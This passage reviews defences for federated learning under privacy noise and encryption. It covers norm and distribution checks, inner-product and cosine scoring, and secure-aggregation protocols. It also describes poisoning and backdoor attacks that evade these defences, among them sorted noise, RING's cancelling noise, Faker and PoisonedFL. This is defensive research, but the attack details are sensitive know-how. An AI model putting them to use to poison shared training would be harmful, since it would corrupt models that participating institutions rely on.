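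These checks stop enormous vectors and noise of the wrong size. They also stop malicious updates sent without noise, which some other defences favour. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such updates on MNIST with 30 clients per round, six of them malicious, at ε = 5. MultiKrum accepted 98% of the noise-free malicious updates and only 42% of the honest ones, because noise-free updates are much closer to each other than noisy ones are.

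Stage one also rejects some honest updates. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects 5% of them by design, or about one in a round with 20 honest clients. This does little harm because the rejected client changes from round to round. The norm check, however, is more likely to reject honest updates with a strong signal, because the signal adds to |u|². If all 16 gradients in a batch pointed the same way, they would add 256, about two standard deviations, and the server would reject roughly 15% of such updates. If a had length 8, it would add only half a standard deviation.

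### An attacker can sort the noise

Neither check depends on the order of the coordinates. Xiang and colleagues recognise that an attacker could rearrange acceptable noise values, but they argue that finding a harmful order is infeasible because d values have d! possible orders.

However, the attacker can maximize the inner product with its target vector without searching, by giving the largest noise value to the coordinate where the target is largest, the second-largest value to the coordinate where it is second largest, and so on. For example, if the noise values are −1.2, −0.3, 0.4 and 1.1 and the target is (2, −1, 0.5, −3), sorting gives (1.1, −0.3, 0.4, −1.2), which has a cosine of 0.98 with the target. Sorting 21,802 values takes a fraction of a second. The cosine is about 0.8 if the target's coordinates all have the same size, and close to 1 if they are roughly normally distributed.

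The sorted update passes stage one as often as genuine noise does, since it contains the same values. But up to 117 units of its length can point in the attacker's direction, whereas an honest signal is at most 16 units long. Xiang and colleagues' argument that stage one limits the damage assumes that an accepted update is a short signal plus random noise, which isn't true of the sorted update. Their experiments didn't include this attack.

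The same weakness affects other uses of the test. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) applies it to noise that servers generate, to catch a compromised server that draws excessively large noise. A server that draws normal noise and then sorts it would pass that check too.

### Stage two: adding up inner products

An attacker can also pass stage one by hiding a poisoned signal under ordinary noise. The server therefore scores the remaining updates:

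1. It computes a gradient r on its own examples.
2. It gives each client the score r·u for this round.
3. It averages the ⌈γn⌉ highest scores, where ⌈γn⌉ is γn rounded up, and sets every score below that average to 0.
4. It adds the result to the client's total from earlier rounds.
5. It selects the ⌈γn⌉ clients with the highest totals, adds up their current updates and divides by n.

At ε = 2, a single round provides a lot of information. If the gradients in an honest batch have an average cosine of 0.3 with r, the client's expected score is 16 × 0.3 = 4.8 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.79, both in units of |r|. An honest client's expected score is therefore six standard deviations above that of a client whose signal is unrelated to r. If s were 5, the gap would be only about one standard deviation, and the server would need many rounds to tell them apart.

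Adding up scores over 25 rounds raises a separation of 1 to 5, but step 3 loses part of this gain by setting low scores to zero. Suppose 20 of 50 clients are honest and γ is 0.4. In units of the noise's standard deviation, honest scores average 1 and malicious scores average 0. Step 3 then reduces the separation per round from 1 to about 0.66, which gives 3.3 after 25 rounds. If malicious scores average −1, the separation per round drops more, from 2 to about 1.1, because a strongly negative score counts the same as a slightly low one.

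Step 3 also helps an attacker who sorts its noise. The attacker can estimate the true gradient from the honest clients' data, so it could aim for a direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with r. It would then score about 58, compared with 4.8 for an honest client. With 20 honest clients and 20 places, this raises the average of the top scores to about 7.5. Nearly all honest scores fall below that average and become zero, so honest clients stop accumulating credit. The attacker gains a large lead, and it can then send harmful updates without losing any of that lead, because negative scores also become zero. Capping the score for a single round would remove most of this advantage.

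### The bound on an honest client's score

Xiang and colleagues justify the inner product with a bound. Consider a batch of one example and no momentum. The example's gradient is ∇F + ξ, where ∇F is the true gradient and ξ is the sampling error. The client sends

u = (∇F + ξ) / |∇F + ξ| + z

The noise z averages to zero and drops out of the expected inner product. The bound is

E[∇F·u] ≥ |∇F|/3 − 8 E|ξ|/3

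The proof has two cases:

- If |∇F| is more than 2|ξ|, the error can cancel at most half of |∇F|² in the numerator, and the denominator is at most 1.5 |∇F|. The inner product is therefore at least |∇F|/3.
- Otherwise, the inner product is at least −|∇F|, because the normalised gradient has length 1. This equals |∇F|/3 − 4|∇F|/3, which is at least |∇F|/3 − 8|ξ|/3.

The right side of the bound is positive only if the true gradient is more than eight times as long as the average sampling error. Each example's gradient would have to lie within about 7 degrees of the true one. Larger batches don't help, because ξ is always the error of a single example. The client normalises each gradient before adding it to the sum.

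Xiang and colleagues expect the condition to hold at least early in training, when gradients are long. But a long gradient isn't enough if the gradients of individual examples differ widely. Suppose an untrained digit classifier gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. For the ten bias parameters of the output layer, an image's gradient is −0.9 at its own digit and 0.1 at the other nine, with length 0.95. Averaged over equally common digits, the gradient is exactly zero, so for these parameters a sample's average gradient consists entirely of sampling error. The ratio may be higher for the other parameters, but eight to one seems unlikely.

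They also point to their experiments as evidence. Those show that the filter works, which requires honest clients to score higher than malicious ones but doesn't require the bound to be positive. The bound is also looser than necessary. Writing v for ∇F + ξ gives

∇F·v / |v| = |v| − ξ·v / |v| ≥ |∇F| − 2|ξ|

This simpler bound is always higher, and it is positive once the gradient is twice as long as the error.

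Even that condition is stricter than the protocol needs. If the gradient has length 1 and the error is perpendicular to it with length 3, the inner product is 0.32, although the published bound is −7.7. If errors in opposite directions are equally likely, the expected inner product can't be negative, however large the errors are.

Skewed errors are more dangerous. Suppose that along one direction, nine examples have a gradient of −1 and a tenth has a gradient of 10. Their average is 0.1, but if each gradient is normalised before averaging, the result is −0.8. An honest client with such data would get a negative score against the true gradient. This could happen when a few rare examples have much larger gradients than the rest.

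### Whether the cosine lacks this bound

Xiang and colleagues claim that cosine similarity never leads to such a bound. In their own protocol, however, it does. The argument is not in their paper but follows from the properties of the noise. Normal noise has no preferred direction, so the average direction of a + z is k·a, where k is a positive number that depends only on the length of a. In the case they analyse, a always has length 1, so k is the same for every client. The expected cosine is then

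E[cos(∇F, u)] = k · E[∇F·a] / |∇F| ≥ k · (1/3 − 8 E|ξ| / (3|∇F|))

This is the same bound divided by the gradient's length and multiplied by k, which is about 1/(s√d), so it is positive under the same condition.

With larger batches, the length of a varies, but the noise is so much longer than a that k hardly changes. Inner product and cosine also rank accepted updates almost identically within a round, because the norm check keeps the updates' lengths within about 2% of s√d at d = 10,000. Switching from one to the other can therefore reorder two clients with positive scores only if their inner products are within about 4% of each other.

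The choice between inner product and cosine matters more when the server adds up scores over rounds. All accepted updates have nearly the same length, so a client's inner-product total is roughly proportional to the sum of |r| · cos(r, u), and rounds with a long server gradient count more. Suppose |r| is 2 in the first 100 rounds and 0.1 in the remaining 1,400. The first 100 rounds then make up 59% of the total weight with inner products, compared with 7% with cosines.

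Whether this is an advantage depends on when the scores are most informative. The following examples ignore the step that zeroes low scores. If honest and malicious clients are one standard deviation apart in each early round but only 0.05 apart in each later one, the final separation is about 10 with inner products and 4.4 with cosines. If the gap stays at one standard deviation throughout, the separation is about 17 with inner products and 39 with cosines. Inner products are therefore better if the server's gradient gets shorter as its scores become less reliable. This would be a sound reason to prefer them, but Xiang and colleagues give a different one.

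The gradient r is also computed from only 20 images. Late in training, the model classifies most of them correctly, and one remaining mistake can determine both the length and the direction of r. Accumulated inner products give extra weight to rounds in which such a mistake makes r long.

The experiments don't test either claim. Those in the appendix vary the privacy level, the share of malicious clients, the server's estimate of that share and the source of its data. None of the runs replaces the inner product with the cosine, or hard selection with graded weights.

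Xiang and colleagues object to graded weights because noise causes bias, but hard selection based on a single round's scores is biased too. Their protocol mostly avoids this by selecting on accumulated scores. After 100 rounds, the current round has little influence on who is selected, and the bias falls to about a tenth of its single-round size. Graded weights based on scores from earlier rounds would also avoid the bias.

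### The theorem for any number of attackers

Xiang and colleagues also state a theorem that, if the loss is strongly convex, the final model will be close to the best one however many clients are malicious. The proof uses the length of the accepted updates but not their scores, so it can't show that scoring by inner product helps.

The proof also has an error. It relies on a result that each gradient step brings the model closer to the optimum by a fixed fraction. That fraction is correct for one particular step size, but the proof also uses it for all smaller ones, so that the step can be shrunk until the other error terms are negligible. A very small step can't move the model closer by that fraction. If the same step size is used throughout, one of the error terms is always at least three times as large as the progress. The support for the protocol therefore comes from its experiments.

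### Results with 60% to 99% malicious clients

The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, the USPS digits and a set of 5,000 images of colorectal tissue. The networks had about 22,000 to 34,000 parameters. Each experiment had 20 honest clients for the first two datasets and 10 for the others, plus enough malicious clients to reach the desired share. At 60% malicious, for example, 30 attackers joined the 20 honest clients. Raising the share of attackers therefore didn't reduce the amount of honest data.

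The table shows accuracy, averaged over three runs, when clients' data had the same distribution. "No attack" means plain averaging with privacy noise. In the other columns, 60% of clients trained on flipped labels and the server used the protocol.

| Dataset | No attack, ε = 2 | Flipped labels, ε = 2 | No attack, ε = 0.125 | Flipped labels, ε = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96% | 96% | 88% | 82% |
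| Fashion-MNIST | 80% | 80% | 70% | 68% |
| USPS | 87% | 86% | 64% | 60% |
| Colorectal | 74% | 74% | 50% | 45% |

At ε = 2, the attack had almost no effect. At ε = 0.125, the strictest privacy level, it lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. The privacy noise itself usually lowered accuracy more. Without noise or attackers, accuracy was 88% on Fashion-MNIST and 80% on the colorectal images. When every client behaved honestly but the server still trusted only 40% of them, the protocol's accuracy at ε = 0.125 was 1 to 6 points below that of plain averaging.

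With 90% malicious clients, accuracy stayed close to its no-attack level when ε was 0.5 or more, but dropped noticeably on some datasets when ε was 0.25 or 0.125. With 95% and 99% malicious clients, the protocol still worked at ε = 2, but accuracy fell sharply at smaller ε, where privacy is stricter. Results were similar when clients had different mixtures of classes.

Xiang and colleagues compare their protocol with two earlier methods:

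- On Fashion-MNIST with small coordinated shifts, it reached 79% with 60% malicious clients at ε = 2. A method from a second 2021 paper by Guerraoui and colleagues had reached 61% with 40% malicious clients at ε = 3.46.
- On MNIST with clients sending random noise, it reached 86% with 60% malicious clients at ε = 0.125. Zhu and Ling's method had reached 43% with 10% malicious clients at ε = 0.4.

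These differences are large, but neither earlier method gave the server clean examples, and Zhu and Ling's result uses a stricter form of privacy, with no failure allowance δ. Random noise is also an easy attack to withstand. With flipped labels at the same privacy level, accuracy on MNIST was 82%, compared with 86% under random noise.

In another test, 60% of clients copied honest updates at first, then began to attack at a point between 20% and 80% of the way through training. At ε = 2, the timing made no measurable difference. Copying honest updates earns about the same score as being honest, so the attackers had no lasting lead in score when they began to attack. An attacker who first built up a lead with sorted noise would be a harder test.

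### Wrong estimates and unsuitable server data

The server needs a reasonable value of γ. In one set of runs, half of the clients were malicious, and each sent a negative multiple of the sum of honest updates, scaled to give the noise its prescribed size. When the server correctly assumed that 50% of clients were honest, accuracy at ε = 0.125 was 88% on MNIST and 49% on the colorectal images. When it assumed 80%, accuracy fell to 80% and 30%, respectively. Assuming 20% lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points on any dataset.

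At ε = 2, even the 80% assumption lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, although with 20 honest and 20 malicious clients it forces the server to select at least 12 malicious ones. Stage one had probably already replaced their updates with zeros. Dividing the sum of 20 honest updates by √20 restores the noise to its normal size but leaves their shared signal √20, or about 4.5, times as long as in one update. At ε = 2, the resulting update fails the norm check more than half the time if the shared signal in one honest update is longer than about 4.4. Stronger noise makes the longer signal harder to detect.

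The server's examples also have to resemble the clients' data. When Xiang and colleagues took them from KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, accuracy at ε = 2 was no higher than 20% on any dataset, even with only 20% malicious clients. The published algorithm doesn't fully explain this. If it selects 20 clients from 20 honest ones and 5 attackers, at least 15 of those selected are honest, whatever the scores. The model should therefore still learn when the attackers send only random noise, yet accuracy on MNIST was 12%. The runs may have used a different γ, or the code may differ from the published algorithm.

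### Backdoors and later work

There seem to be no independent tests of the protocol. Xiang and colleagues left backdoor attacks to future work, and later research suggests that privacy noise makes them harder to detect. Li, Wang and colleagues found that pairs of malicious clients had clearly higher cosine similarity than other pairs when updates had no noise, but that the similarity was close to zero for all pairs once noise was added.

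Their attack, RING, exploits this. The malicious clients each draw a noise vector and subtract the group's average from it. Every poisoned update then looks noisy, but the noise cancels when the server adds the updates. Across four datasets and six defences, RING made the model give the attacker's answer on 90.3% of targeted inputs on average, compared with 57.5% when malicious clients added ordinary privacy noise instead.

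The six defences did not include the protocol by Xiang and colleagues. Stage one would probably stop RING in its original form, because subtracting the average of six noise vectors reduces their squared length by a sixth, and the norm check on the MNIST network tolerates a difference of only about 3%. But the attackers could multiply their noise by √(6/5), which would restore its length and still allow it to cancel. Stage two might not stop them either, because malicious clients also train on ordinary examples and can receive positive scores. The norm check would still prevent them from greatly amplifying the backdoor signal, and the noise would cancel fully only if the server selected the whole group.

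The privacy guarantee is also limited because it covers one example at a time. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues point out that records from a specialised hospital may share patterns that noise meant to hide a single record can't conceal. Their method avoids this problem by having a trusted server add the noise after combining the updates. *DP-BREM* (2023) also adds noise at that point, and one version uses secure aggregation so that clients don't have to trust the server. In both methods, the updates lack the noise pattern that stage one checks for.

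## Scoring encrypted or compressed updates

Clients can also hide their updates by encrypting them, so that the server learns only the sum. In a simple form of secure aggregation, every pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel when the server adds up all the masked updates.

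The sum of the updates is enough for plain averaging but not for scoring each client. For example, the updates (1, 2) and (1, 2) add up to (2, 4), and so do (61, 22) and (−59, −18). The inner product of the sum with r gives only the total of all the clients' scores. To score clients one by one, the server needs a protocol that computes on updates it can't read.

### Cheap and expensive operations

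Secret sharing splits a hidden number x into pieces that look random. For example, one server holds x + m and another holds m. To add two hidden numbers, or to multiply one by a known number, each server works on its own pieces. Multiplying two hidden numbers s and v requires the servers to exchange messages. One standard method uses a Beaver triple, which consists of two random hidden numbers γ and ω and their product. The servers reveal only s − γ and v − ω, which look random, and then use

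sv = (s − γ)(v − ω) + (s − γ) · ω + (v − ω) · γ + γω

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers it cannot decrypt. The Paillier system can add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known numbers. Fully homomorphic systems can also multiply two encrypted numbers.

Division, square roots and comparisons are slow with either tool because each takes many simpler steps. Under encryption, even the simple steps are slow. Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, measured 2.9 milliseconds for the basic operation of Paillier encryption, about 58,000 times as long as an ordinary multiplication.

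The inner product r·u is easy to compute if r is public, because it only requires multiplying hidden numbers by known ones and adding the results. The cosine also requires dividing by the norm of u, which adds one multiplication of hidden numbers per parameter, a square root and a division. Setting negative scores to zero requires a comparison.

### Normalising first and checking the norm

A client can scale its update to norm 1 before hiding it. If r also has norm 1, the inner product of the update and r is their cosine similarity.

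A malicious client could skip scaling its update to length 1. If weights are proportional to scores, an update of length 10 gets 10 times the weight and is also 10 times as long, so it pushes the weighted sum 100 times as far. The protocol therefore has to compute |u|² from the hidden coordinates and reveal it. This needs no square root, and it reveals almost nothing about an honest client's data, because the result should always be 1.

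*Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2025) uses this check with a tolerance of 2%. The check needs some tolerance because secret sharing works with whole numbers, so clients randomly round each coordinate up or down to a multiple of 1/1,024. Larger models need finer rounding because, with a million parameters, this rounding would add about 16% to the squared norm and honest clients would fail the check.

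Some schemes instead rely on the client to normalise its model correctly. In DDFed, the system described in *Dual Defense* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), clients normalise and encrypt their models, but the published algorithm has no step that checks the norm.

### One cosine, computed by two servers

Qin and colleagues run FLTrust, which uses positive cosines as weights, on hidden updates. They use two servers, A and B, that must not collude, and B holds the clean dataset.

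1. Before training, each client gives B a random seed. The client and B use it to generate the same mask m in each round.
2. The client sends u + m to A.
3. B computes r from its dataset. A computes r·(u + m) and sends the result to B, which subtracts r·m to get r·u.
4. The servers find the norm from |u|² = |u + m|² + |m|² − 2(u + m)·m. A knows the first term and B knows the second. For the third, A uses encrypted coordinates of m that B sent in advance. A multiplies each by the matching coordinate of u + m, adds up the results and sends the encrypted total to B, which decrypts it.
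5. B calculates the cosine and the client's weight, which includes FLTrust's rescaling to the length of r.
6. B sends A the weights and the weighted sum of the masks. A subtracts this sum from the weighted sum of the masked updates, which leaves the combined update.

Suppose u = (3, 4), m = (10, −6) and r = (1, 0). A receives only u + m = (13, −2). It sends B the inner product of this vector with r, which is 13, and B subtracts 10 to get 3. The three terms for the squared norm give 173 + 136 − 2 × 142 = 25, so |u| is 5 and the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6.

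The square root, the division and the cut-off at zero take little computation because B does them on unencrypted numbers. Step 4 is slow because it takes one encrypted multiplication per parameter. Qin and colleagues speed it up by compressing the vectors first.

### Random projection

A random projection replaces a vector of d coordinates with a much shorter one of k coordinates. In a common version, each new coordinate is the sum of all the old ones with random plus and minus signs, divided by √k. The squared length stays the same on average, with a typical relative error of about √(2/k), which depends on k but not on the size of the model. With k = 1,120, the error is about 4% for the squared length and 2% for the length.

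Projection also approximately preserves inner products, because

a·b = (|a + b|² − |a − b|²) / 4

If updates a and b have norm 1 and the projection changes the squared lengths of a + b and a − b by at most a fraction ε, the error in the inner product of a and b is at most ε. For example, if the true inner product is 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the inner product after projection lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

If the server also estimates the norms from the projected vectors, their errors can add to this, and the cosine then lies between about 0.18 and 0.44. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* gives a worst-case bound of this kind, but the errors often partly cancel. For instance, two identical vectors have identical projections, so their estimated cosine is exactly 1 even if the estimated norm is wrong.

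Qin and colleagues use projection only to estimate the norm and compute the dot product r·u exactly, so the cosine always has the right sign. With ε = 0.2, the estimated cosine is between 0.91 and 1.12 times the true one. The paper's version of this bound has the two sides reversed. FLTrust's rescaling divides by the estimated norm again, so a client's weight can be up to 17% too low or 25% too high before the server divides by the sum of the trust scores.

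The tests used 100 clients, of which the servers sampled 10 per round. With up to 40% malicious clients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of house numbers stayed about as stable as with unencrypted FLTrust. Accuracy also stayed stable when every model was compressed by a factor of 10,000. For the smallest model, this leaves only 27 coordinates and a typical error of 27% in the squared norm. FLTrust therefore seems to tolerate imprecise norms when the inner products are exact.

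Compression made the computation 25 to 35 times faster and cut traffic between the servers about 17-fold. Traffic doesn't fall further because B still has to send the weighted sum of the masks at full length. The timings seem to be for a 512-bit Paillier modulus, the public number whose prime factors form the secret key. Researchers factored a number of that size in 1999, and current practice is to use at least 2,048 bits, so a secure version would be slower.

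### Comparing every pair of hidden updates

Projection helps more when a defence compares every pair of clients. ABBR, the system in *Practical Framework*, splits each update between two servers. Both servers generate the same public matrix of random signs, so projecting the hidden updates takes only additions and subtractions. The servers then compute distances between the shortened vectors, run the filter under encryption, and combine the accepted updates at full length.

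The required k depends on the number of clients n and the chosen error:

k ≥ (4 + 2η) · ln(n) / (ε² − ε³)

where η controls the probability of a larger error. With ε = 0.1 and η = 1, ABBR uses 1,599 coordinates for 10 clients. The guarantee covers one pair at a time, and for a cosine it can fail with a probability of up to 13%. Some of the 45 pairs may therefore have larger errors, although the typical error in a squared distance is only about 3.5%.

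The table shows the cost of one round of FLAME, the clustering defence, with 32 clients and a model with 11 million parameters.

| | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14,840 seconds | 133 seconds |
| Traffic between servers | about 17,200 GB | about 3.7 GB |

With 128 clients, the version without projection did not finish within the limit of 30,000 seconds, while ABBR took about 960.

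An error in a distance can make the filter accept a malicious update in place of an honest one. So if an accepted update is longer than the median, ABBR also shortens it to the length of the shortest update in the round.

The accuracy tests used ten clients per round, two of them malicious, and ran without the encryption. MultiKrum and FLAME accepted and rejected clients about as accurately with projection as without it. On CIFAR-10 with no attack, projection lowered FLAME's accuracy from 77.9% to 75.4%, and nearly doubling k raised it to 76.9%.

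The success rate of one backdoor attack against FoolsGold, which looks for clients that send similar updates, fell from 92% without projection to 2.7% with it. FoolsGold accepted all the malicious updates in both versions, so the drop came from ABBR's length limit rather than from projection. The same limit may have helped the other filters, and the comparison would be clearer if the versions without projection had used it too.

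### A polynomial instead of a cut-off

Xia and colleagues want to hide the scores from everyone, including the server. No one can then check whether a score is negative, so they replace FLTrust's max(0, x) with a polynomial, which needs only additions and multiplications. With rounded coefficients, it is

h(x) = 0.469x³ + 0.566x² + 0.186x + 0.014

The table compares the two rules for the earlier example of four clients.

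| | Cosine 0.9 | Cosine 0.6 | Cosine 0.1 | Cosine −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust weight | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| FLTrust share | 56% | 37.5% | 6% | 0 |
| Polynomial weight | 0.981 | 0.430 | 0.038 | −0.013 |
| Polynomial share | 68% | 30% | 2.7% | −0.9% |

The polynomial favours high cosines more strongly than FLTrust does. An honest client with rare data and a cosine of 0.1 gets less than half the share it would get under FLTrust. Negative cosines get weights close to zero, falling to −0.076 at a cosine of −1.

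A negative weight reverses the update, but Xia and colleagues argue that an attacker can't exploit this. An attacker who sends an update with a cosine of −0.8 pushes the model in the opposite direction with a weight of 0.013. Sending the reversed update instead would push the model in the same direction with a much larger weight, because its cosine would be 0.8.

This argument leaves out the sum of the weights, which the server divides by. If honest clients have cosines of 0.1 and a third of all clients send updates with a cosine of −1, the sum is close to zero and the combined update can become very large. The server prevents this by rescaling the combined update to the length of its own update and reversing it if it points away from r.

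The small constant in the polynomial is a weakness when honest cosines are low. An update at right angles to r gets a weight of 0.014, more than a third of what an honest client with a cosine of 0.1 gets, whereas FLTrust would give it zero weight. Attackers can also easily construct such an update, because the server sends r to all clients before they share their updates. The server could make this harder by sending r only after clients have committed to their updates.

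The next table shows accuracy on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data with 40 clients, 10 of them malicious. Without an attack, the baseline accuracy was 63.9%.

| Attack | FLTrust | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 56.5% | 50.3% |
| Min-Max | 59.9% | 62.4% |
| Small coordinated shifts | 25.0% | 30.1% |
| Optimised against trimmed mean | 59.8% | 62.4% |
| Optimised against Krum | 59.1% | 58.8% |
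| Optimised against the method itself | 60.2% | 63.4% |

The polynomial did about as well as FLTrust overall, and both failed against small coordinated shifts. However, the 58.8% accuracy comes from a modified version that skips the final rescaling. With rescaling, accuracy under that attack was 17.9%. A server operator has to choose one version without knowing which attack to expect, and the paper doesn't report how the modified version did against the other attacks on this dataset.

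Neither method stopped scaled backdoors, which succeeded 92% of the time with FLTrust and 96% with the polynomial. Cao and colleagues had reported at most 3% for FLTrust, so the success rate against FLTrust seems to depend heavily on the setup.

A low degree matters because the clients do the calculation on shares, and each multiplication makes the shares harder to decode. With 40 clients, 10 attackers and no dropouts, the paper's first protocol, ByITFL, can keep updates private from the server and up to three colluding clients. A polynomial of degree 6 would lower that limit to two. Each client's traffic in ByITFL also grows at least with the cube of the number of clients. The second protocol, LoByITFL, reduces this to linear growth and keeps updates private from up to 29 colluding clients in the same example, but it needs a trusted third party to hand out Beaver triples before training.

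### What the scores reveal

An inner product with a known r gives one linear equation in the coordinates of u, which reveals little about an update with millions of coordinates. What it does reveal can still be sensitive. If r was computed mainly from images of one disease, a high score would suggest that the hospital that sent the update has patients with that disease. A server that could score the same update against as many linearly independent reference vectors as it has coordinates could reconstruct the update completely.

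The four systems differ in who learns what, apart from the combined update.

| System | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Each client's cosine and norm to server B, and each client's weight to server A |
| ABBR | Which clients the filter accepts, and optionally how much it shortens their updates |
| DDFed | Noisy scores of all clients to every client |
| Xia and colleagues | Squared norms, which are all close to 1 |

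Xia and colleagues hide even the sum of the weights. The clients multiply both the weighted sum of updates and the sum of weights by the same random number, which cancels when the server divides the first by the second. Xia and colleagues also point out that two earlier secret-sharing versions of Krum, BREA and ByzSecAgg, reveal all pairwise distances to the server. If some clients collude with the server and disclose their own updates, these distances help locate the honest updates.

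DDFed needs only one server, which computes encrypted scores by comparing the last layer of each client's model with that of the previous global model. Clients hold the decryption key, so they decrypt the scores, choose which clients to accept, and vote. The system took about 12.4 seconds per round on MNIST, compared with 10.3 for unencrypted averaging. If even one client gave the server the key, the server could decrypt every update.

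DDFed's server adds noise to the encrypted layers before scoring them, to stop clients from learning about each other through the scores. The server combines the original models, so the noise never enters the global model. Xu and colleagues report that the defence still works at ε = 0.01, a very strict privacy setting.

This may be because the noise barely affects the selection. As the algorithm is written, the server adds the same noise vector to every client's layer, which shifts all the scores by the same amount. The clients use the mean score as the threshold, so the shift doesn't affect which clients are selected. The shared noise also gives little protection, because a client knows its own model and the global model and can therefore calculate its true score, work out the shift and subtract it from everyone else's score. Independent noise for each client would prevent this, but at ε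 = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001 its standard deviation would be about 480 times the sensitivity, so it would swamp any cosine unless the sensitivity was very small.

Noise on scores does less damage to the model than local noise on updates. With a clean reference vector r of length 1, noise added to a score disturbs it as much as local noise with the same standard deviation per coordinate. But local noise also remains in the average of the updates and biases a graded average towards r, while independent noise on the scores does neither. However, noise on the scores protects only the scores, so the encryption has to protect everything else.

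Masks can also fail if clients use them carelessly. In two masked schemes, LSFL and Split Aggregation, clients added the same mask to every coordinate of an update. According to Qin and colleagues, later analyses found that this exposed the distribution of the update's values, shifted by an unknown amount. For example, (0.3, 0, 0, −0.2) with a mask of 50 becomes (50.3, 50, 50, 49.8). The differences between coordinates are still visible, and if most parameters haven't changed, the most common value is the mask itself.

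## How much harm an accepted update can do

No score catches every poisoned update, so a server also needs to know how much damage an accepted one can do. Suppose it accepts an update of length R if the cosine with the reference vector r is at least c. The update has a part along r and a sideways part at right angles to r. The score doesn't check which way the sideways part points, and its length can be up to

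R · √(1 − c²)

This is 44% of the update's length at c = 0.9, 87% at c = 0.5 and 99.5% at c = 0.1. If the server averages n accepted updates with equal weights and m of them come from colluding attackers, the attackers can move the average sideways by up to

(m/n) · R · √(1 − c²)

With 20 attackers among 100 clients, this is 0.17R at c = 0.5 and 0.20R at c = 0.1. Krum doesn't dilute an attack this way, because it gives all the weight to the one update it selects.

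Because r is only an estimate of the true gradient, a small step perpendicular to r can raise the loss, whereas it would hardly change the loss if r were exact. If r has a cosine of 0.8 with the true gradient, an update accepted at c = 0.5 can have a cosine of −0.12 with the true gradient, and one accepted at c = 0.1 can have a cosine of −0.52. Either update would raise the loss if the server applied it alone. A backdoor can also do harm while barely affecting the overall loss.

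### When honest cosines are low

Heterogeneous data and privacy noise lower the cosine scores of honest updates, so the server has to lower the threshold c. The table shows the effect for 80 honest clients and 20 colluding attackers whose updates score exactly c. All updates have length 1, and the figures omit the perpendicular components of the honest updates, which mostly cancel.

| Honest cosine | Threshold | Average moves along r | Attackers push sideways | Angle between average and r |
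|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 8° |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 37° |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 68° |

From the first row to the last, the attackers' push grows by two thirds, but the movement along r shrinks by more than nine tenths. The attackers gain mainly because each honest update contributes so little in the direction the honest updates share. Noise alone can produce the values in the last row, as in the earlier example with 10,000 parameters and s = 0.1.

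A stricter threshold helps little. Raising c from 0.1 to 0.5 shortens the longest possible sideways part by only 13%. Halving the sideways part requires a threshold of 0.87, which would exclude nearly all honest clients in the last two rows. Limiting length works better as long as attackers can send longer updates than honest clients. If attackers can send updates twice as long as honest ones, halving the limit halves their push without shortening honest updates. Once all updates have the same length, lowering the limit further only reduces the learning rate.

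In *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?*, Wang, Hu and Zou (2023) tested ShieldFL, a defence that evaluates local models by cosine similarity, with one attacker among 100 clients. The attacker enlarged its model, which left the cosine unchanged, and the error on MNIST rose from 9% to 90%. With FLTrust, which rescales every update, a single attacker raised the error only from 9% to 10%.

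### Faker: the same score, different parameters

Faker, the attack in these tests, exploits the fact that a similarity score reduces a whole model to one number, so many different models have the same score. An attacker uses Faker to search for a model that the defence will accept but whose parameters differ greatly from those of honest models. Each attacker needs only its own local model and knowledge of the defence.

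Wang and colleagues tested Faker on seven datasets and against eight defences. By their measure, it reduced accuracy 1.1 to 9.0 times as much as two earlier attacks. With 20 attackers among 100 clients and moderately heterogeneous MNIST data, it raised FLTrust's error to 90%, while the earlier attacks left it at 8% or less. Limiting the length of updates kept the error to 18% on MNIST, but the error still reached 90% on CIFAR-10.

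In the paper's main tests, one Faker attacker among 100 clients raised the error by at most 10 points for every defence except ShieldFL, although the paper presents Faker as dangerous with a single attacker. The bound suggests a limited effect like this for a client with a hundredth of the weight.

The FLTrust result is probably too pessimistic. The paper describes FLTrust as comparing the clients' complete local models with the server's model, but it compares updates. Complete models are nearly always similar, because all clients start the round from the same global model. Suppose the global model has length 10, and two clients send opposite updates of length 1, both at right angles to the global model. The updates have a cosine of −1, but the resulting local models have a cosine of 0.98. Faker multiplies parameters of the local model by positive numbers, which guarantees a positive cosine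 between complete models but not between updates.

### Small pushes in a constant direction

The two best-known evasive attacks date from 2019. Inner product manipulation reverses the honest average, so comparing updates with a clean reference vector exposes it. *A Little Is Enough* is harder to detect because its small shift doesn't have to point against that vector. The effect of either attack depends on how consistently it pushes the model in the same direction from round to round.

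Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that an attack's later updates partly cancel its earlier ones. They trained a model on MNIST with the trimmed mean as the defence and added one fake client for every five genuine ones. They then measured how often the fake clients reversed the direction in which they pushed a parameter. With an attack optimised against the trimmed mean, the fake clients reversed about 10% of their pushes per round for nearly 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. Later, the rate rose above 40% and the model recovered.

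Reversals reduce how far a parameter typically moves. If every push has size 1, a parameter moves 1,000 units in 1,000 rounds without reversals. If reversals happen at random, it typically moves about 95 units at a reversal rate of 10% and about 39 units at 40%.

PoisonedFL, an attack by Xie and colleagues, pushes the global model in a random direction chosen at the start. It makes its updates smaller when the model stops moving that way, a sign that the server is filtering them out. The attacker knows nothing about the defence or the honest clients' data and updates. Xie and colleagues report that PoisonedFL broke eight defences on five datasets, in many cases reducing the model to random guessing.

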